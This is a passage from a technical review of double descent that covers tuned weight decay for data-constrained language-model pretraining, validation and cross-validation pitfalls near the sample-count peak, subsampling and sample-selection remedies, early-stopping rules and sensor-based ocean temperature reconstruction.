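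The best weight decay rose with model size, fell as the amount of text grew, and stayed at around 0.8 when the ratio of parameters to tokens was constant. The best penalty for ridge regression follows a similar pattern. When the loss averages squared errors over the samples, that penalty is $d\sigma^2/(n\|\beta\|^2)$, which also depends on the ratio of parameters to samples when signal and noise are fixed. The resemblance may be partly coincidental, since AdamW's weight decay is not equivalent to a ridge penalty.

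Newer experiments support tuning. In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained models of five sizes, from 72 million to 1.4 billion parameters, on data sets of 100, 200, 300 and 400 million tokens. They tuned weight decay, learning rate and number of epochs separately for each of the 20 combinations, and the best weight decay was always far above 0.1. For a model with 257 million parameters trained on 100 million tokens, tuning weight decay lowered the loss from 3.88 to 3.42.

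Extra text helped larger models more. To describe this, Xu and colleagues fitted the loss for $N$ parameters and $U$ different tokens with

$$E + \left(a\,N^{-r} + b\,U^{-r/(1+\alpha)}\right)^{\alpha/r},$$

where the other letters are positive constants. This loss can only fall as $N$ or $U$ grows, so the formula could not reproduce a peak. Yet its typical error over the 20 results was only 0.008. When they fitted it to the three smaller data sets, it predicted the results for 400 million tokens just as well. A large peak within this range would have spoiled the fit, although a small one between the tested sizes could have escaped notice.

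Strong weight decay has a cost when there is little repetition. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, trained hundreds of models for up to 16 epochs and estimated how much repetition adds to the loss. In the simplest version of their formula, the added loss is

$$P \cdot R \cdot \frac{N}{U},$$

where $R$ is the number of passes through the text after the first. Raising weight decay from 0.1 to 1.0 cut the coefficient $P$ by about 70%. But after a single pass, where $R = 0$, the models with stronger weight decay had a higher loss at every compute budget.

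The best weight decay therefore depends on the amount of compute per token of text. For a dataset of 250 million tokens, Lovelace and colleagues used their formula to choose a model size and number of epochs for each compute budget. With a weight decay of 0.1, doubling compute from the second-largest budget to the largest slightly raised perplexity (the exponential of the loss), from 22.9 to 23.1. With a weight decay of 1.0, the same increase lowered it from 21.7 to 20.3. They note that their formula does not capture double descent.

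Strong weight decay also makes it harder to judge a run before it ends. Kim and colleagues found that it slowed the fall in validation loss early in training, but the loss then fell quickly near the end and finished lower. Comparing runs halfway through would have favoured the run that finished worse. They recommend comparing models only at the end of training, which rules out abandoning slow-starting runs to save computation.

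Averaging several models reduced the loss further. According to the fitted curves of Kim and colleagues, a single model with well-tuned weight decay would approach a loss of 3.43 as its size grew without limit. An average of three models with 300 million parameters each did better. A large average usually did best when its members had half the weight decay and twice the epochs of the best single model. This fits Patil and Du's result that averaging can take the place of a penalty in linear regression.

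When weight decay was tuned separately for each model size, larger models did better in all these experiments, but the largest had only 1.4 billion parameters. Stronger weight decay also brought no benefit when Kim and colleagues continued training an existing 3-billion-parameter model on 4 billion tokens of mathematical text.

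## Small data sets: why the sample-count peak is harder to control

Choosing a penalty or a stopping time takes labelled examples that the model doesn't train on, and small data sets have few to spare. Pickering and Sapsis (2022), in *Information FOMO*, therefore regard sample-count double descent as a particular threat in practice. They argue that practitioners can try several model sizes or stop training early, but that the number of samples is nearly always fixed and often too small for proper validation.

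Practitioners cannot raise the sample count at will, only lower it, as they do when they hold out a validation set. They can still move the peak by changing the effective model complexity (EMC). The harder problem is choosing a model size, penalty or stopping time with so few examples to check the choice.

### How a validation set can create or hide a peak

In the regression with 1,000 features and $\sigma = 0.1$, the peak is at 1,000 samples. Suppose we have 1,250 samples and fit to completion. The table shows the excess error for validation sets of different sizes. The last column gives the standard error of the measured test error as a percentage of that error. For $m$ validation examples it is $\sqrt{2/m}$, because the prediction errors here are normally distributed.

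| Held out | Training samples | Excess error | Relative standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,250 | 0.04 | – |
| 50 (4%) | 1,200 | 0.05 | 20% |
| 125 (10%) | 1,125 | 0.08 | 13% |
| 250 (20%) | 1,000 | unbounded | 9% |
| 350 (28%) | 900 | 0.19 | 8% |
| 500 (40%) | 750 | 0.28 | 6% |

Holding out 20% of the 1,250 samples for validation, a common choice, leaves 1,000 for training, which is exactly at the peak. Anyone comparing methods on this validation set would reject least squares, although its excess error is only 0.04 when it is trained on all the data. The best ridge penalty would remove the peak, but the excess error would still be about 0.095 with 1,000 samples, compared with 0.034 with all 1,250.

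With 1,000 samples in total, the danger comes from refitting after validation. Holding out 10% leaves 900 for training, and the validation set correctly shows an excess error of about 0.19. Many practitioners then refit the model on all 1,000 samples, expecting more data to help. If they train to completion, the refitted model is at the peak, and they have no labelled examples left to detect this.

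The simplest way to avoid this is to keep the model trained on 900 samples. Refitting is also safe with a suitable penalty. In this regression the best penalty is the same at every sample count, so refitting with it lowers the excess error from 0.155 to 0.095. With a deep network, the best penalty and stopping epoch may change when you return the held-out data to the training set, but reusing the old settings is probably still much better than training to completion.

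Cross-validation uses the data more fully. It divides the examples into $k$ parts, trains $k$ models that each leave out a different part, and averages their errors on the parts they left out. Every example is used for validation once, but each model still trains on only $(k-1)/k$ of the data. Suppose the peak is at 1,000 samples. With 1,250 samples and five parts, all five models train on 1,000 samples, so their errors are measured at the peak. With 1,000 samples and ten parts, each model trains on only 900, so cross-validation misses the peak even though the final model, trained on all 1,000, will be at it.

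*Mitigating multiple descents* (Patil, Kuchibhotla and colleagues, 2022) warns that the bias from holding out samples is severe when samples and features are similar in number. Leaving out one example at a time largely avoids this bias, because each model trains on $n - 1$ samples. For ridge regression, a standard shortcut computes all $n$ errors from a single fit. A neural network needs $n$ separate training runs, which may be practical if both the network and the data set are small.

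### What 100 validation examples can distinguish

An error rate $e$ measured on $m$ independent examples has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{e(1-e)}{m}}.$$

If a network's true error is 20%, its measured error has a standard error of 4 percentage points with 100 examples and 0.4 with 10,000. With 100 examples, a network with a true error of 20% can easily look worse than one with 23%. Testing both networks on the same examples helps, because only the examples that exactly one of them gets right affect the comparison. If these make up 10% of the total, the difference in measured error has a standard error of about 3 points, compared with almost 6 if each network had its own 100 examples.

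A parameter sweep adds another problem, because the measured error of the network it selects is usually too low. Suppose 20 networks all have a true error of 20%, and their measured errors on 100 examples vary independently. The lowest measured error would average about 12.5%. In a real sweep the effect is smaller, because the networks share validation examples and make many of the same mistakes. Still, an unbiased estimate of the selected network's error requires another set of examples, which a small data set may not have.

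Patil and colleagues proved a bound on how much a noisy choice can cost. It covers any collection of $K$ linear models under fairly mild conditions on the data. With probability at least $1 - n^{-A}$, the chosen model's test error exceeds the lowest in the collection by a relative amount of at most

$$C\sqrt{\frac{\log K + A\log n}{m}},$$

where $C$ is a constant and $A$ can be any positive number. Trying ten times as many models raises the bound only slightly, whereas cutting the validation set to a quarter doubles it.

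Patil and colleagues bound the relative error because some models near the peak have enormous test errors, which validation can only measure with very large absolute uncertainty. These models are still easy to tell apart from good ones. In the regression, 100 validation examples measure test error to within about 14%, which is more than enough to distinguish a test error of 0.20 (with 900 samples) from one of 1.01 (with 990).

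Even a roughly chosen ridge penalty removes the peak and does better than discarding 100 samples. With 1,000 samples, a penalty four times too strong or too weak raises the excess error from 0.095 to 0.12, and one that is wrong by a factor of ten raises it to 0.17.

Validation can still miss the best model. *An Empirical Study of Data Scale, Model Complexity, and Input Modalities* (2026) fitted polynomials of increasing degree to 50 and 150 noisy samples. With 50 samples, both validation and test error followed a pattern similar to double descent. The polynomial that validation selected had a higher test error than the best one in the second descent. The benefit of more data depended strongly on the degree. Tripling the data made little difference at degrees 4, 22 and 52. Above a degree of about 60, the test error rose rapidly with 50 samples, but with 150 it was still fairly low at degree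 70.

### Enlarging the model or stopping early

Enlarging the model moves it away from the threshold without using up any labels. In the regression, even features unrelated to the label help. Suppose we have 1,000 samples and 1,000 features, and we add 111 random features. The error formula depends only on the ratio of samples to features, which is now 0.9, so the excess error falls from unbounded to 0.19. Discarding 100 samples instead would have the same effect.

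Experiments with neural networks also support using larger models for small data sets. The networks in *Penalizing Localized Dirichlet Energies in Low Rank Tensor Products* had no peak in test error, but widening them lowered the error even with the smallest training sets.

In the collider experiments in *Double Descent and Overparameterization in Particle Physics Data*, error peaked as model size increased. With 3,000 training events, choosing the best checkpoint of each run removed the peak, and very large networks kept improving as they grew. With 150,000 events, the error still rose temporarily around the threshold. Early stopping therefore worked better on the smaller data set, the opposite of what one might expect if scarce data makes double descent harder to control. However, the smaller data set was used with a 3-layer network and the larger one with a 16-layer network, so depth could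 explain the difference.

The researchers also chose the checkpoints by their error on test data, as in the 2019 experiments with optimal early stopping. If Jeffares and van der Schaar are right that ordinary regularization removes double descent, the main danger for people with small data sets is training to completion without regularization.

A device like the circuit in *Analog Physical Systems Can Exhibit Double Descent* has a fixed number of adjustable parameters. Its user can't avoid the peak by making the model larger, and must either limit its training or change the number of training points.

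### Discarding samples at random

Patil and colleagues turned the idea of using fewer samples into a general method. It works with any training procedure and takes four steps:

1. Set aside a small validation set.
2. Draw random subsets of many different sizes from the remaining data.
3. Train the same procedure on each subset, or train on several subsets of each size and average their predictions.
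4. Keep the subset size with the lowest validation error.

If the full training set is at a peak, training on a smaller subset gives lower error. Patil and colleagues proved that, as samples and features both grow at a fixed ratio, the method's error is at most the lowest that the original procedure reaches with the same number of samples or fewer. This upper limit never rises as the number of samples per feature increases. The proof assumes only that the procedure's error approaches a predictable value in large data sets, and it holds even if the model is wrong.

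The guarantee is weakest for small data sets, where it is needed most, because it ignores the loss of training samples to the validation set. In simulations, Patil and colleagues used 1,000 samples, 900 for training and 100 for validation, and varied the number of features from 100 to 10,000. The method removed the peak, but with one subset per size it sometimes did worse than least squares on all 1,000 samples. With 500 features, noise of variance 1 and a signal of variance 4, for example, the error formula gives a test error of 2.00 for 1,000 samples and 2.25 for 900. The discrepancy disappeared with about 2,500 samples.

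A method can also satisfy the guarantee without being accurate. When noise and signal have equal variance, a single minimum-norm fit does no better than predicting zero until there are more than two samples per feature. Up to that point, the best subset is empty, so the error never rises only because the method uses none of the data. With one sample per feature, ridge regression with the best penalty would reduce the excess error to 62% of the signal's variance.

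Averaging over several subsets of each size recovers much of this loss. In the simulations, averaging lowered the error most near the threshold, though Patil and colleagues could not yet explain why theoretically. Patil and Du's later work suggests how large the gain can be, since averaging over all subsets of the best size does as well as the best ridge penalty in the large-size limit.

Patil and colleagues' second method uses the samples that a single subset leaves out. It fits one subset, then fits the remaining errors on another and adds the two fits together. The first fit captures most of the signal, so the second can miss much of the rest with little loss. The method helps only if the signal is stronger than the noise.

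The next table shows how these remedies perform on the regression with 1,000 features and 1,000 samples. We assume we already know the best setting for each, so the results leave out any accuracy lost by choosing settings through validation.

| Remedy | Excess error |
|---|---|
| None: fit all samples to completion | unbounded |
| Discard 100 samples | 0.19 |
| Add 111 irrelevant features | 0.19 |
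| Fit 890 samples, then correct the fit with the other 110 | 0.17 |
| Stop training at a good time | at most 0.12 |
| Use the best ridge penalty, or average over many subsets of the best size | 0.095 |

Discarding data is therefore one of the weaker remedies. Its main advantage is that it requires no change to the training procedure, so it can help someone who has to use software that offers no regularization penalty and no control over training time.

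### Choosing which samples to keep

Pickering and Sapsis choose samples deliberately instead of drawing them at random. Their method trains several networks from different starting weights and scores each sample $x$ by

$$a(x) = \frac{p(x)}{p_\mu(\mu(x))}\,\sigma^2(x).$$

Here $\mu(x)$ is the networks' average prediction and $\sigma^2(x)$ is the variance between their predictions. The fraction divides the probability density of the input by that of the predicted output, so it is larger when the input is more common or its predicted output is rarer. A high score means the networks disagree about a sample likely to matter for predicting rare events.

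In each round, the program picks the 50 highest-scoring samples from the whole data set, including those already in the training set. It adds the new ones and retrains the networks. As the training set grows, the networks fit it less exactly, and their predictions begin to differ on samples already in it. These samples fill more and more of the top 50, and the selection ends, without needing a validation set, when the top 50 contains no new samples.

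Pickering and Sapsis tested the method on simulated ocean waves, predicting the largest future wave from eight numbers describing the starting conditions. With randomly spread samples, the network's error reached a low at 1,500 samples, rose to a peak, and did not fall back to that low until about 15,000. Dividing the 20,000 available samples equally between training, validation and testing would leave about 6,700 for training, close to the peak. The selection method kept about one sample in 20 and reduced the median error from 20% to 1% of the mean squared output. Two networks worked nearly as well as ten, but with two the method selected about a quarter more samples.

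This result is impressive, but it comes from 20,000 noise-free simulations, a far easier case than a few hundred noisy measurements. Pickering and Sapsis acknowledge that sufficiently noisy data need further work. A wrong label could make the networks' predictions for a sample differ, so the method might select mislabeled samples instead of avoiding them. The method also requires the input distribution, and it chooses its starting samples by first training on the full data set. If the full data set is at the peak, this first model is poor, and so is the starting selection.

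Pickering and Sapsis's simpler example may involve a different kind of peak. A Gaussian process, which draws a smooth curve through the data, became unstable when its training set grew from 14 to 24 points. They point out that this model has only two tunable parameters, so the usual comparison of parameter count with sample count cannot explain the peak. Without a noise term, a Gaussian process can fit any number of distinct points exactly, so it never crosses an interpolation threshold. They note that adding a noise term would remove the instability, but they consider this wrong for noiseless data.

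### Computing a stopping time from the training data

For linear models, the stopping rule in *A Data-dependent Early Stopping Rule using Rademacher Complexity with L1-norm* needs only training data, which saves the cost of validation. It stops near the first minimum of the training loss plus a complexity term:

$$\frac{\|v(t)\|_1}{n} + \frac{2C\,\|a(t)\|_2}{\sqrt n},$$

where $v(t)$ contains the training errors at time $t$, $a(t)$ contains the weights, and $C$ is a bound on the typical length of an input. The first term falls during training and the second grows with the weights. Together with a constant, the sum is an upper bound on test error that holds with high probability. Both terms follow from the eigenvalues of the data, so a program can compute the stopping time without training the linear model.

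The rule is accurate when data are plentiful. In one test, a network with four hidden layers reduced images of the digits 3 and 5 to ten numbers each, and a linear model learned from 10,000 images to tell the two digits apart. The rule gave a stopping time of 342 steps, while the test data gave 356. But the timing hardly mattered here, because the test loss was 0.1166 at either step and 0.1172 after full training.

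When parameters outnumber samples, the second term starts growing faster than the first falls almost immediately, so the rule gives a stopping time close to zero. The same happened with 512 samples and 256 inputs drawn from a Pareto distribution, which produces occasional extreme values. With 16,384 samples from the same distribution, the rule gave a stopping time of 45 steps, compared with 46 from the test data.

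The rule also fails at the peak for the regression with 1,000 features, which occurs at 1,000 samples. A rough calculation of how fast the two terms change at the start suggests that the rule gives a stopping time of zero until there are more than about 5,300 samples. By then early stopping can gain almost nothing, because fitting to completion gives an excess error of only about 0.002. Label Wave also needs no validation set, but its designers meant it for noisy labels, not for small data sets.

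### Ocean temperatures from 100 sensors

Other data can sometimes help us choose a penalty. Klishin, Kutz and Manohar (2026), in *Origins and mitigation of double descent in reduced order modeling*, used a few sensors to reconstruct maps of sea-surface temperature at 44,219 locations. They first used 1,381 weekly maps to find 100 patterns that describe most of the variation. For each new map, they then used only the sensor readings to estimate how strongly each pattern was present.

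This is a linear regression with 100 unknown weights, and each sensor supplies one sample. When Klishin and colleagues fitted the weights by least squares, the error spiked near 100 sensors. It reached about ten times the normal variation in temperature with carefully placed sensors, and more than 100 times with random placement. The spike appeared even with perfect sensors because the patterns left out of the model act as noise, as omitted features do in the earlier regression.

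With careful placement, the error had a local minimum at about 80 sensors, so a user with 100 could do better by ignoring 20 of them. A single bad sensor can also raise the error well before the threshold. In the random placement, the 24th sensor was in a spot where the 100 patterns barely vary, and adding it raised the error to about ten times the normal variation.

A ridge-type penalty removed the spike completely. Klishin and colleagues set its strength for each pattern from the expected sensor noise and the pattern's variance in the historical maps, so they did not have to hold out any sensors. Penalties far below the calculated strength brought the spike back, and much stronger ones raised the error. The exact strength mattered less, much as in the regression with 1,000 features.

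Klishin and colleagues kept their training set fixed at 1,381 maps, and they stress that its size does not cause the peak in their problem. The mathematics is the same as for the sample-count peak, but their method of setting the penalty depends on a long record of similar maps. A hospital with 200 patients and no comparable earlier data could not use that method.

Ignoring sensors is not always safe either. Klishin and colleagues also used sparse measurements to speed up the simulation of a wave equation, where errors build up because each time step starts from the previous approximation. For this simulation, they recommend a tuned penalty or extra measurement points instead of fewer.

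### What scarcity makes impossible

The threshold can be detected even with a small data set, and without a validation set. In a linear model, the inputs alone are enough, because their smallest non-zero singular value drops close to zero at the threshold. Klishin and colleagues used this kind of information to predict their entire error curve in 3 seconds, whereas measuring it took about 50 minutes. In a network trained to completion, a training error that has only just reached zero is a rougher sign of the threshold.

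Forecasting the effect of new data is much harder. Suppose we have enough extra data for validation and train the regression on 800, 850, 900 and 950 samples. The excess errors are 0.24, 0.21, 0.19 and 0.24. The error has started to rise, but we can't infer from these four values that it will fall back to 0.19 at 1,053 samples. In linear regression, we can calculate this from the formula. For a deep network, the only sure way to find out is to collect and label more data, which may be impossible for a rare disease or an expensive experiment.

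With 500 samples and 1,000 features, the excess error is about 0.51 with or without the best penalty, because the samples contain no information about half of the signal. Without prior knowledge of which weights are likely, no method can do noticeably better on average. At 1,000 samples, however, almost all of the error of a fully trained model is avoidable, and a penalty within a factor of ten of the best one avoids most of it.
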